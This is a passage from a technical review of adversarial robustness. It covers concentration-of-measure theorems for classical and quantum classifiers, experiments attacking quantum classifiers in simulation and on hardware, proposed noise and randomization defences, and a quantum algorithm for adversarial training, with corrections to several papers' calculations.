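Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian function Φ used earlier. The table gives this limit for 500 dimensions and for the numbers of features in a CIFAR-10 image and a typical ImageNet input.

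| Dimensions | Clean error 1% | Clean error one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.104 | 0.213 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that moved points along the inner sphere, so that the correct label never changed, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Across 60 networks of three designs, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical limit for the network's error rate.

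A classifier can still be both accurate and robust on these spheres. One that checks whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 is always right and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15, as expected from the separation argument of Yang and colleagues. One of the three designs learned a perfect solution of this kind when trained on unlimited data. When trained on a million points, it reached an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹ or less but still had adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues started the same design from a perfect solution and continued training, errors appeared because training lowered the average loss while the worst-case loss rose.

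### Three more theorems from 2018

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result from spheres to any concentrated space. If a classifier has a clean error of 1%, for example, an adversary can move almost every input to a nearby one that the classifier gets wrong. The paper uses the error-region definition, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the perturbed input itself.

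Their theorem covers many kinds of data, including inputs made of n independent parts, where the adversary needs to change only about √n parts. In strings of 10,000 random bits, for example, the number of ones averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the 1% of strings with the most ones have at least about 5,116. If a classifier is wrong on exactly these strings, an adversary can turn a typical string into an error by flipping about 116 bits, just over 1% of them.

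Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not assume any clean error. Their inputs lie in a cube, like images whose features run from 0 to 1. They assume that the probability density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform distribution over the cube, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of an input with a different prediction, with probability at least

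1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. For comparison, opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 input cube are 55 apart. The theorem compares the prediction with the original label, so it applies even to a perfect classifier. For such a classifier, the perturbation may have changed the correct label, and the error-region definition does not count the new prediction as a failure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also distinguishes between theorems that start from an error region and those that need only a change of prediction.

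*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for classes that satisfy a transportation-cost inequality, such as Gaussian classes. The inequality limits how far probability mass must move to turn a class's distribution into another one, and the limit is lower when the two distributions are more alike.

### Whether photographs are concentrated

Photographs are far from satisfying these assumptions. If each feature of a CIFAR-10 class took values in only half of its range, the class would fill 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube. U would then be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues would be vacuous for l2 budgets below about 18, while the usual budget is 0.5. Real classes are far more restricted, because almost every random setting of the pixels looks like noise.

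The number of features matters less than how the data vary. Copying every pixel of each picture into a block of four quadruples the number of features and doubles the l2 distances between pictures, but it adds no new variation. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the data distribution, rather than the dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

Gilmer and colleagues checked how far the limit for spheres applies to handwritten digits. They constructed a region that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average l2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3 to its nearest error. Based on geometry alone, a network with a similar clean error could therefore be about five times as robust. The limit is looser for digits because they vary mostly along a few directions, whereas points on a sphere vary equally in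 all directions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates concentration from samples of real datasets and also finds that it cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples.

Conversely, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, much of the data's probability must lie in regions of very small volume. A robust classifier is right only on inputs that lie at least ε inside a class's region, and in high dimension, shrinking a region slightly removes nearly all its volume. For example, trimming 0.01 from every side of a unit cube with 3,072 dimensions leaves about 10⁻²⁷ of its volume. Photographs can meet the requirement because they occupy so little of the cube. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the result for spheres as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

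### Random quantum states

Quantum states seem a more natural place for concentration, since n qubits have d = 2ⁿ amplitudes. Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, consider random unitaries. A unitary is the d × d matrix that describes a noise-free circuit, and applying a random one to a fixed starting state produces a random state. Let m be the clean error, and let the adversarial risk be the probability that some unitary within distance ε of the input is misclassified. According to their theorem, this risk can stay at or below R only if

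ε² < (4/d) ln(2/(m(1 − R))).

The proof uses the fact that random unitaries are concentrated. If a region contains at least half of the probability, all but a share √2·exp(−dε²/4) of unitaries lie within ε of it. The error region is smaller than half, so the proof expands it twice:

1. Choose ε₁ so that √2·exp(−dε₁²/4) is just below m. Expanding the error region by ε₁ must then cover more than half of all unitaries. Otherwise the part left over would contain at least half, and expanding that part by ε₁ would miss less than m and so reach the error region, which is a contradiction.
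2. Choose ε₂ so that √2·exp(−dε₂²/4) is just below 1 − R. Expanding again by ε₂ covers more than R.

An adversary who can move an input by ε₁ + ε₂ can therefore push the risk above R. Liu and Wittek add the squares ε₁² and ε₂² instead of squaring the sum, which leaves out the term 2ε₁ε₂. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) restates the theorem with the correct sum. The table shows both limits on ε for R = 0.5 and 20 qubits, where d is about a million.

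| Clean error m | Limit as Liu and Wittek state it | Limit with the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0048 | 0.0063 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0076 | 0.0093 |

The scale of these numbers depends on how distance is defined. The formula in the appendix takes the square root of the summed squared differences between all matrix entries, with no normalisation, although the appendix calls the distance normalised. By this measure, two random unitaries on 20 qubits are typically √(2d), or about 1,450, apart, so a perturbation of 0.006 is a few millionths of the typical distance.

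In the formula, lower clean error permits a larger budget, and the limit disappears when m is zero, so the formula does not describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It also does not guarantee that a more accurate classifier will be more robust, because it gives only a necessary condition for robustness.

The attack also does little harm to a classifier that measures each state once. Changing a unitary by 0.0063 changes the state it prepares by at most 0.0063 in trace distance, so single-shot accuracy falls by at most 0.63 percentage points. The theorem matters for classifiers that find the sign of an average output. For a typical random state of 20 qubits, that average is about 0.001 from zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, so finding its sign takes around a million copies of the state.

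### Security against quantum advantage

Liu and Wittek propose a trade-off between security and quantum advantage. In their main example, Alice wants to classify a state she can describe but not prepare. She orders copies from Bob, who may send a slightly different state. To be safe, she must measure the overlap between the state she ordered and the one she received precisely enough to detect any change that could alter the label. With the method Liu and Wittek assume, measuring the overlap to a precision of η takes at least 1/(Δη²) copies, where Δ is the probability that the check fails.

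Liu and Wittek calculate that η must be of order 1/d², so the check takes on the order of d⁴ copies. For 20 qubits, with m = 0.01, R = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, their formula gives more than 10²³ copies. Some quantum algorithms are expected to finish in a number of steps that grows only with the number of qubits, which is the logarithm of d. A check that needs d⁴ copies would cancel that advantage. Liu and Wittek find the same scaling if Alice can prepare the state but has to order the classifying circuit from Bob.

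The exponent of 4 comes from a faulty step. The theorem limits the total change to a unitary with d columns, but when the starting state is a basis state, only one column determines the resulting state. Liu and Wittek assume that this column changes no more than the average column, but an adversary can put the whole change into it. The limit on the trace distance between states is then of order 1/√d instead of 1/d, so Alice needs precision of order 1/d and a number of copies of order d². In the 20-qubit example, she needs about 50 billion copies.

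A simple example confirms that the larger distance is right. Suppose a classifier on 20 qubits is wrong on exactly the 1% of random states that overlap most with some fixed state. Half of all random states are then more than 0.0013 from an error in trace distance, but Liu and Wittek's conversion would limit this distance to less than 0.000005. Later work repeats the mistake. For example, *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) describes the distance to the nearest adversarial example as shrinking like 2⁻ⁿ for n qubits, when it should be 2^(−n/2).

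Even with the correction, the exponential speed-up is still lost, because d² also grows exponentially with the number of qubits. But the correction shows that the resources required depend on the checking method and on the assumption that inputs are random states.

### States generated from a simpler distribution

Liao and colleagues object that no practical task has random states as inputs. Angle encoding with one qubit per pixel turns images into product states, in which no qubit is entangled with another. A random state has zero probability of being a product state, so a theorem about most random states could fail for every encoded image. It is also unclear how to label a random state correctly, so Liao and colleagues use the prediction-change definition and find that it gives much the same limit for random states.

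A more realistic model replaces the random states with encoded images. A generator turns random Gaussian numbers into an image, as some image-generating networks do, and the encoding turns the image into a state. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the Gaussian numbers changes the image only slightly. Gaussian distributions are also concentrated, but the relevant distance does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. If no class has more than half of the probability, at least half of the inputs are within a distance of 1.36, measured in the Gaussian space, of an input with a different prediction. The limit on robustness is the furthest that a move of this length can shift the encoded state.

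For a generator that changes the pixel values by a fixed total amount, this limit falls only as 1/√n for n qubits. If the total change is 1, the trace distance is about 0.34 for 20 pixels and 0.056 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. For a random state of 784 qubits, the limit would be of order 2⁻³⁹², which is less than 10⁻¹¹⁷.

Even the mild decline depends on keeping the total change fixed as the number of pixels grows. If each pixel instead changed by a fixed amount, as might happen when the same picture is drawn at a higher resolution, the total would grow with n and the trace distance would approach its maximum of 1.

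The theorem by Liao and colleagues gives only an upper limit on robustness, so it does not establish the mild decline in robustness that they describe. It shows that the argument from concentration no longer implies extreme vulnerability, but a particular classifier could still fail at much smaller perturbations. They did no experiments to test whether this happens.

They propose a defence with a guarantee. The classifier first measures each qubit separately, finds the encoded image that best fits the results, and classifies that image. This prevents an adversary from using states that do not correspond to any image. But the guarantee is weak for large inputs. With 100 qubits, if the nearest encoded image with another label is at a distance of 0.5 (in the trace norm, which is twice the trace distance), the guarantee covers perturbations of only about 0.0003.

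### An adversary who can change only the data

In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) instead restrict the adversary to changing the classical data before encoding, so it can reach only the states that the encoding allows. They consider weak, local and universal attacks on a two-class classifier whose label is the sign of an average output y between −1 and 1.

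A weak attack changes every feature slightly. If a state has output y, its label cannot change when the state moves by a trace distance of less than |y|/2. This is the earlier bound p − ½ in different notation. The guarantee is useless for random states, whose outputs are close to zero, but Dowling and colleagues point out that training pushes outputs away from zero. They argue that if the average output on the correct side exceeds ½ and there are enough training examples, new inputs from the same distribution will withstand perturbations of trace distance up to ⅛.

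An average output of ½ does not guarantee protection at ⅛ for most inputs. A third of them could have an output of 1 on the correct side and the other two thirds an output of ¼ or slightly less, which is too low for the guarantee. An average of ½ may also be unattainable, because Helstrom's limit caps the average output on the correct side at the trace distance between the average states of two equally common classes. Under amplitude encoding, those average states can be close together, as described earlier, with a trace distance below ½.

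A local attack makes large changes to a few features, such as a single pixel. Under amplitude encoding, this barely changes the quantum state that represents a large image. Under angle encoding, it can put one qubit in a completely different state. Whether this changes the label depends on the circuit, and the attack has no effect if the circuit never carries information from the altered qubit to the measured one. Dowling and colleagues prove that the probability of a given change in output is small when the circuit spreads information slowly. Physicists measure this spreading with an out-of-time-order correlator.

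That theorem assumes that the encoded inputs resemble random states in their averages and variances, which the paper acknowledges will not hold in general. The protection also limits the classifier, because a circuit that carries no information from a qubit cannot use the corresponding feature. The paper cites evidence that trained circuits tend to spread information quickly, which would leave them without this protection.

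A universal attack applies one perturbation to every input. *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers* (2021) shows that such perturbations exist for a given quantum classifier. Under angle encoding, however, an adversary who can change only the data must rotate each qubit separately. Dowling and colleagues conjecture that no set of these rotations reverses every label if the circuit is complex enough. They measure complexity by operator entanglement, which is low when the circuit turns an operation on one qubit into separate operations on individual qubits, and high when the result cannot be separated.

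One theorem covers attacks that reverse every output exactly without changing its size. Separate rotations can come close to such an attack when operator entanglement is low, and they can match it for circuits built only from Clifford gates, a restricted set that classical computers can simulate. When operator entanglement is high, separate rotations stay far from this attack, but they might still succeed in another way, so the general claim remains a conjecture.

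Simulations partly support this. Dowling and colleagues trained adversaries to find the best separate rotations against random circuits of up to 34 layers. The share of labels the adversaries reversed fell sharply as the circuits became deeper. With more than six qubits, it fell to about one half, no better than a strong random perturbation. The adversaries did better on handwritten zeros and ones, compressed to one number per qubit, than against random circuits, but they weakened noticeably once the number of layers passed about twice the number of qubits.

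This is a narrow kind of robustness. The deep circuits prevented the adversary from pushing accuracy far below chance, but a perturbation that reverses half of the labels at random still reduces a two-class classifier to 50% accuracy. The digits also did not require depth, because a circuit with very few layers can classify them accurately. Deep circuits with high entanglement can be hard to train, and Dowling and colleagues leave open whether a circuit can keep this protection and still learn well. If it cannot, protection against universal attacks would reduce clean accuracy because of the difficulty of training rather than the geometry of quantum states.

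## What experiments on quantum classifiers show

Small perturbations can fool trained quantum classifiers, both in simulation and on a real chip. Adversarial training protects the classifiers against the attack used in training. It is still unclear whether this protection lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, because the experiments involve few qubits, easy tasks and mostly weak attacks.

### Attacks in simulation and on a chip

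Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum adversarial machine learning*, simulated quantum classifiers for handwritten digits. They shrank MNIST images to 16 by 16 pixels so that each fit into eight qubits under amplitude encoding, and added one or two qubits for the output. One circuit distinguished 1s from 9s with 98% clean accuracy, and a deeper one distinguished among 1s, 3s, 7s and 9s with 91.6%.

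The attacker knew the circuit and followed the gradient of its loss, in one step or three. The table also includes a third classifier, which sorted simulated images of cold atoms into two phases of matter with about 90% accuracy on unperturbed images. The trace distances follow from the average overlaps between original and perturbed states.

| Task | Attack | Average overlap | Average trace distance, at most | Accuracy under attack |
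|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | Three steps | 0.923 | 0.28 | 15.6% |
| 1 or 9 | One step | 0.901 | 0.31 | 0.0% |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | Three steps | 0.943 | 0.24 | 23.7% |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | One step | 0.528 | 0.69 | 0.0% |
| Phases of matter | Three steps | 0.988 | 0.11 | 31.6% |
| Phases of matter | One step | 0.952 | 0.22 | 6.3% |

Lu and colleagues describe the changes to the pictures as almost imperceptible, but most of them are not small when measured as changes to the quantum state. For comparison, a perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 budget would move a typical amplitude-encoded picture by a trace distance of at most about 0.06. The classifiers also had small margins. In one example, the circuit that classified four digits gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.41. At least one other digit therefore had a probability of 0.20 or more, so the trace-distance guarantee covered perturbations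 of at most about 0.11.

Random noise did much less damage than the attacks. When Lu and colleagues applied depolarizing noise to each qubit, accuracy fell gradually as the overlap decreased, instead of collapsing suddenly. Deeper circuits were more accurate under an attack with a fixed number of steps. Depth generally raised clean accuracy too, so these circuits show no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

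The researchers then trained a circuit on 20,000 digits together with attacked copies, which they recomputed in every round. It reached more than 98% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. But the test used the same attack as the training, with steps half as long as those of the three-step digit attacks in the table, and the researchers warn that such a circuit does worse against other attacks. The result also gives no clear comparison between ordinary and adversarial training, because they do not say which digits they used. If the task was 1 against 9, clean accuracy stayed the same, but the number of training images matches the four-digit task, where a deeper circuit had reached only 91.6%.

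Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, ran the first such experiment on hardware. They used ten qubits of a 36-qubit chip to tell medical scans of hands from scans of breasts, again at 16 by 16 pixels. They added the pixel values to the trainable rotation angles throughout the circuit, because amplitude encoding would have required a highly entangled state that is hard to prepare. The classifier reached 97% accuracy on test images, but it misclassified every scan after an attack that changed the images almost imperceptibly.

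The same chip also classified quantum states that it had produced. Some were localized states, in which the qubits keep a trace of their starting pattern, and the others were thermal states, in which that pattern disappears. The classifier's accuracy on clean states was nearly perfect. The attack added one operation that barely changed each state. Out of ten attacked states of each kind, the classifier misclassified all the localized ones and half of the thermal ones.

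Adversarial training made the scan classifier resistant to perturbations from the same attack. For one attacked scan of a hand, the average output rose from −0.26 to 0.18, where a positive value means "hand". This corrected the label, but only by a small margin. With an average output of 0.18, a single measurement would still be wrong 41% of the time, and a further change of 0.09 in trace distance could reverse the label.

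### Encoding and circuit depth

In *SoK*, Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) compared encodings and circuit depths on larger tasks. They simulated nine-qubit classifiers for all ten MNIST digits and for AZ-Class, a collection of Android malware in 23 classes. To fit the inputs into nine qubits, they kept only the directions in which the data vary most, nine for angle encoding and 512 for amplitude encoding. A small classical layer then turned the nine measured averages into a predicted class. For comparison, they trained a classical network on the full inputs.

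The researchers attacked all the models with projected gradient descent and reported the share of clean accuracy that each one kept. Multiplying each share by that model's clean accuracy gives its accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Classifier | MNIST, clean | MNIST, budget 0.01 | MNIST, budget 0.10 | Malware, clean | Malware, budget 0.01 | Malware, budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle encoding, 2 layers | 66.0 | 32 | 3 | 49.8 | 19 | 15 |
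| Angle encoding, 50 layers | 76.9 | 25 | 2 | 32.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Amplitude encoding, 2 layers | 50.7 | 14 | 2 | 40.1 | 13 | 0 |
| Amplitude encoding, 50 layers | 92.6 | 22 | 0 | 67.0 | 15 | 0 |
| Classical network | 96.6 | 95 | 9 | 95.9 | 93 | 10 |

Nowmi and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off, because the deep amplitude-encoded circuit has the highest clean accuracy of the quantum models but is less robust than the shallow angle-encoded one. Other results in the same table do not fit this pattern. Adding layers to the amplitude-encoded circuit raised both its clean accuracy and, at the smaller budget, its accuracy under attack. On the malware data, adding layers to the angle-encoded circuit lowered both. The classical network had the highest clean accuracy and, at the smaller budget, by far the highest accuracy under attack.

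The same nominal budget also allows a larger total change when the input has more numbers. A shift of 0.01 in each of 512 numbers has an l2 size of 0.23, compared with 0.03 for nine numbers. If the attacks acted on the compressed inputs, as seems likely, the amplitude-encoded circuits faced larger perturbations. The compression also removed different amounts of information for the two encodings. The gap between them may therefore come partly from the test conditions.

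The shallow angle-encoded circuit's result on malware should also be treated with caution. A tenfold increase in the budget lowered its accuracy only from 19% to 15%. Either the circuit gives very stable answers for some inputs, or the gradients don't lead the attack to the perturbations that would fool it. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, could help distinguish these explanations. The choice of attack mattered for the 50-layer angle-encoded circuit, which at a budget of 0.10 on malware kept 15% of its clean accuracy under a one-step attack but only 3% under projected gradient descent.

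Hardware noise changes the ranking of the circuits more than the attacks do. With 1% depolarization at each gate, the two-layer angle-encoded circuit still had 59.2% accuracy on MNIST, but the 50-layer amplitude-encoded circuit fell from 92.6% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing. Even the two-layer amplitude-encoded circuit fell to 9.9%, perhaps because preparing 512 amplitudes takes many gates.

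Depolarizing the whole state would leave the most probable outcome unchanged, but it can change the label these classifiers give, because a classical layer computes that label from the nine averages. When noise shrinks the averages toward zero, the layer's fixed offsets can decide the answer, and the classifier then gives nearly every input the same label. The researchers trained the layer without noise. Training it on noisy outputs might recover some of the lost accuracy.

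### A difference of one test input

Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, measured clean accuracy before and after adversarial training. Their data are points on a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The simulated circuit has two qubits and four trainable parameters, and each coordinate of a point sets the rotation angle of one qubit. They trained a second circuit against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.15 times the standard deviation of a coordinate.

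Clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 87.0%, which Catak and colleagues interpret as the classical trade-off appearing in a quantum model. The test set had only 100 points, so the fall is a net change of one correctly classified point. The standard error of an 88% accuracy on this test set is about 3.2 percentage points, so a different sample could easily shift the result by more than one percentage point even if the circuit stayed the same. Detecting a true difference of one percentage point would take more than 8,000 test points per circuit if each circuit had its own test set. Testing both circuits on the same points would require fewer, but training results also vary between runs.

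The gain in robustness is equally uncertain. According to the text, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by two to five percentage points at budgets between 0.15 and 0.25, but the detailed results at a budget of 0.2 give 84.0% for both circuits. Even if adversarial training had corrected five test errors and introduced none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Every adversarial example that fooled the first circuit also fooled the second.

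Because an attack on the quantum state barely affected accuracy, Catak and colleagues also infer that the classifier is vulnerable through its classical inputs rather than its quantum states. But their attack on the state adds random noise to the encoding angles, and in this circuit each angle comes directly from one input coordinate. Both attacks therefore change essentially the same two numbers, so the experiment again compares adversarial perturbations, which follow the gradient, with random noise.

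### Attacks made for another model

An attacker without access to a quantum classifier can design perturbations for a classical network and hope that they also work on the quantum classifier. Lu and colleagues tried this with two classical networks and three attacks. The perturbed digits reduced the classical networks' accuracy to 1% or less. They reduced the quantum classifier's accuracy from 92% to between 52% and 68%, depending on the attack and the classical network.

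A quantum classifier can resist attacks designed for a classical classifier without being more robust. Suppose that one classifier adds up the first hundred features of an input and another adds up the next hundred. An attack on the first classifier changes only those first hundred features, so it has no effect on the second. But an attacker who knows which features the second classifier uses may be able to fool it with a perturbation of the same size.

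A transferred attack uses one perturbation chosen to fool another model. Accuracy under that attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and often a loose one. Attacks designed for the four-digit quantum classifier itself left it with at most 24% accuracy. A failure to transfer shows that the two models respond to different patterns, which can protect the quantum model in practice if attackers cannot query it or build a good copy of it.

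Resistance to corrupted training labels is also poor evidence that a classifier will resist perturbed inputs. When Nowmi and colleagues changed half of the training labels, the 50-layer amplitude-encoded circuit still reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST, or 97% of its clean accuracy, while the classical network dropped to about 48%. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.10, the accuracy of the same kind of circuit fell to almost zero.

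### Noise as a defence

Du and colleagues propose using depolarization to protect quantum classifiers. Their argument relies on differential privacy, a concept from data protection. An algorithm is differentially private if a small change to its input can change the probability of any result by only a limited factor.

Depolarization gives a quantum classifier this property. Suppose that the noise has strength p, that there are K classes and that the attack moves the state by a trace distance of at most τ. The noise keeps every class probability at or above p/K, and it reduces the largest possible change in a probability from τ to (1 − p)τ. An attack can therefore multiply a class probability by at most

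R = 1 + K(1 − p)τ/p.

It can also divide a probability by at most R. If the predicted class is more than R² times as probable as every other class, the label cannot change.

For example, two classes might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the noise. The table gives the largest trace distance for which this argument guarantees the label, and roughly how many measurements are enough to find the label with 99% probability.

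| Noise strength p | Class probabilities after noise | Guaranteed trace distance | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 and 0.10 | None | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.26 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.38 | 1,660 |

Du and colleagues' formula for the number of measurements scales correctly with the noise, as 1/(1 − p)², but its constant is 16 times too small. Without noise, the formula implies that one measurement finds the label in this example almost 99% of the time, but the true figure is 90%.

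Adding noise increases the guarantee but not the classifier's actual robustness. With enough measurements, depolarization doesn't change the labels of clean or perturbed states, so the same perturbations fool the classifier with and without the noise. In this example, the simple bound described earlier guarantees 0.4 without any noise. The guarantee from differential privacy approaches 0.4 as p approaches 1 but never exceeds it.

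When each input is measured once, noise limits the damage from an attack but also lowers clean accuracy. The two-class classifier in the earlier example had 95% clean accuracy and at least 90% robust accuracy at a trace-distance budget of 0.05. Depolarization of strength 0.5 halves the largest loss an attack can cause, from 5 percentage points to 2.5, but it lowers clean accuracy to 72.5%. Robust accuracy therefore falls to between 70% and 72.5%.

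### Random encodings and smoother circuits

Another proposed defence randomizes the encoding, for instance by sending each encoded input through a random circuit that the attacker does not know. Nowmi and colleagues did not test it because the random gates made the circuits too deep to simulate, even on computers with large memories.

A noise-free circuit preserves the trace distance between any two states, so random gates of this kind cannot move the encoded inputs further apart. They can make a harmful perturbation harder for an attacker to find, but it still exists. The defence depends on keeping the circuit secret, so tests should include attackers who know the circuit or can estimate its effect from repeated queries.

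Berberich and colleagues tested their penalty on large encoding weights. The penalty lowers the bound on how fast a circuit's output can change. They simulated a four-qubit circuit that estimated a parameter of a chaotic sequence from its first 12 values. This is a regression task, so they measured squared error rather than accuracy. They trained on 200 sequences and tested on 800, with 50 random starting points for each setting.

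A moderate penalty roughly halved the error on clean test sequences and also lowered the error under noise, probably because it reduced overfitting to the small training set. A penalty about seven times as large gave the lowest error under strong noise but raised the clean error again, trading accuracy for robustness. A circuit with a fixed encoding had a higher error on clean data than the trainable circuits, but under strong noise it did better than the trainable circuit without a penalty.

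This experiment used random perturbations. For each noise level, the researchers made 100 noisy copies of the test set and recorded the highest average error on any copy. An adversary would choose the worst perturbation for each sequence separately, which could raise the average error far above the recorded maximum.

### A quantum algorithm for training classical networks

Quantum computers might also help to train robust classical networks. *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the large amount of computation that adversarial training requires.

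The algorithm treats the perturbation and the network's parameters as one list of numbers that changes at every step. It uses polynomials to approximate operations within each step, such as taking a sign or bringing a perturbation back within the budget. It then adds products of the numbers to the list as new variables, which makes each polynomial step approximately linear in the longer list and turns all of training into one large system of linear equations.

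The researchers' test case has 144 input features and 60 parameters, for a total of 204 numbers. Including every product of two numbers gives 41,820 variables per step, or about five billion values over 120,000 steps, which 33 qubits could hold as amplitudes. Quantum algorithms can solve some systems of this kind in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of their size, but in Wang and colleagues' setting, the main part of the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

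This speed-up requires training stable enough that approximation errors do not build up, equations that each involve few variables, and a quantum computer that can load the starting data efficiently. Reading out the final parameters is also difficult, because a measurement reveals only a little about a quantum state. The speed-up therefore also depends on the assumptions that the final parameters make up a large enough part of the solution and that most of them are zero or negligible. The simulation on the digits 0 to 4 checks how the simplified training behaves, but it does not demonstrate a speed-up.

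If the algorithm works, it returns approximately the same network as classical adversarial training, with about the same clean and robust accuracy. It cannot remove a trade-off that comes from the data or the model. It could still help indirectly, since reducing the computation needed for training would allow larger networks and more examples, which have raised both accuracies in classical experiments.
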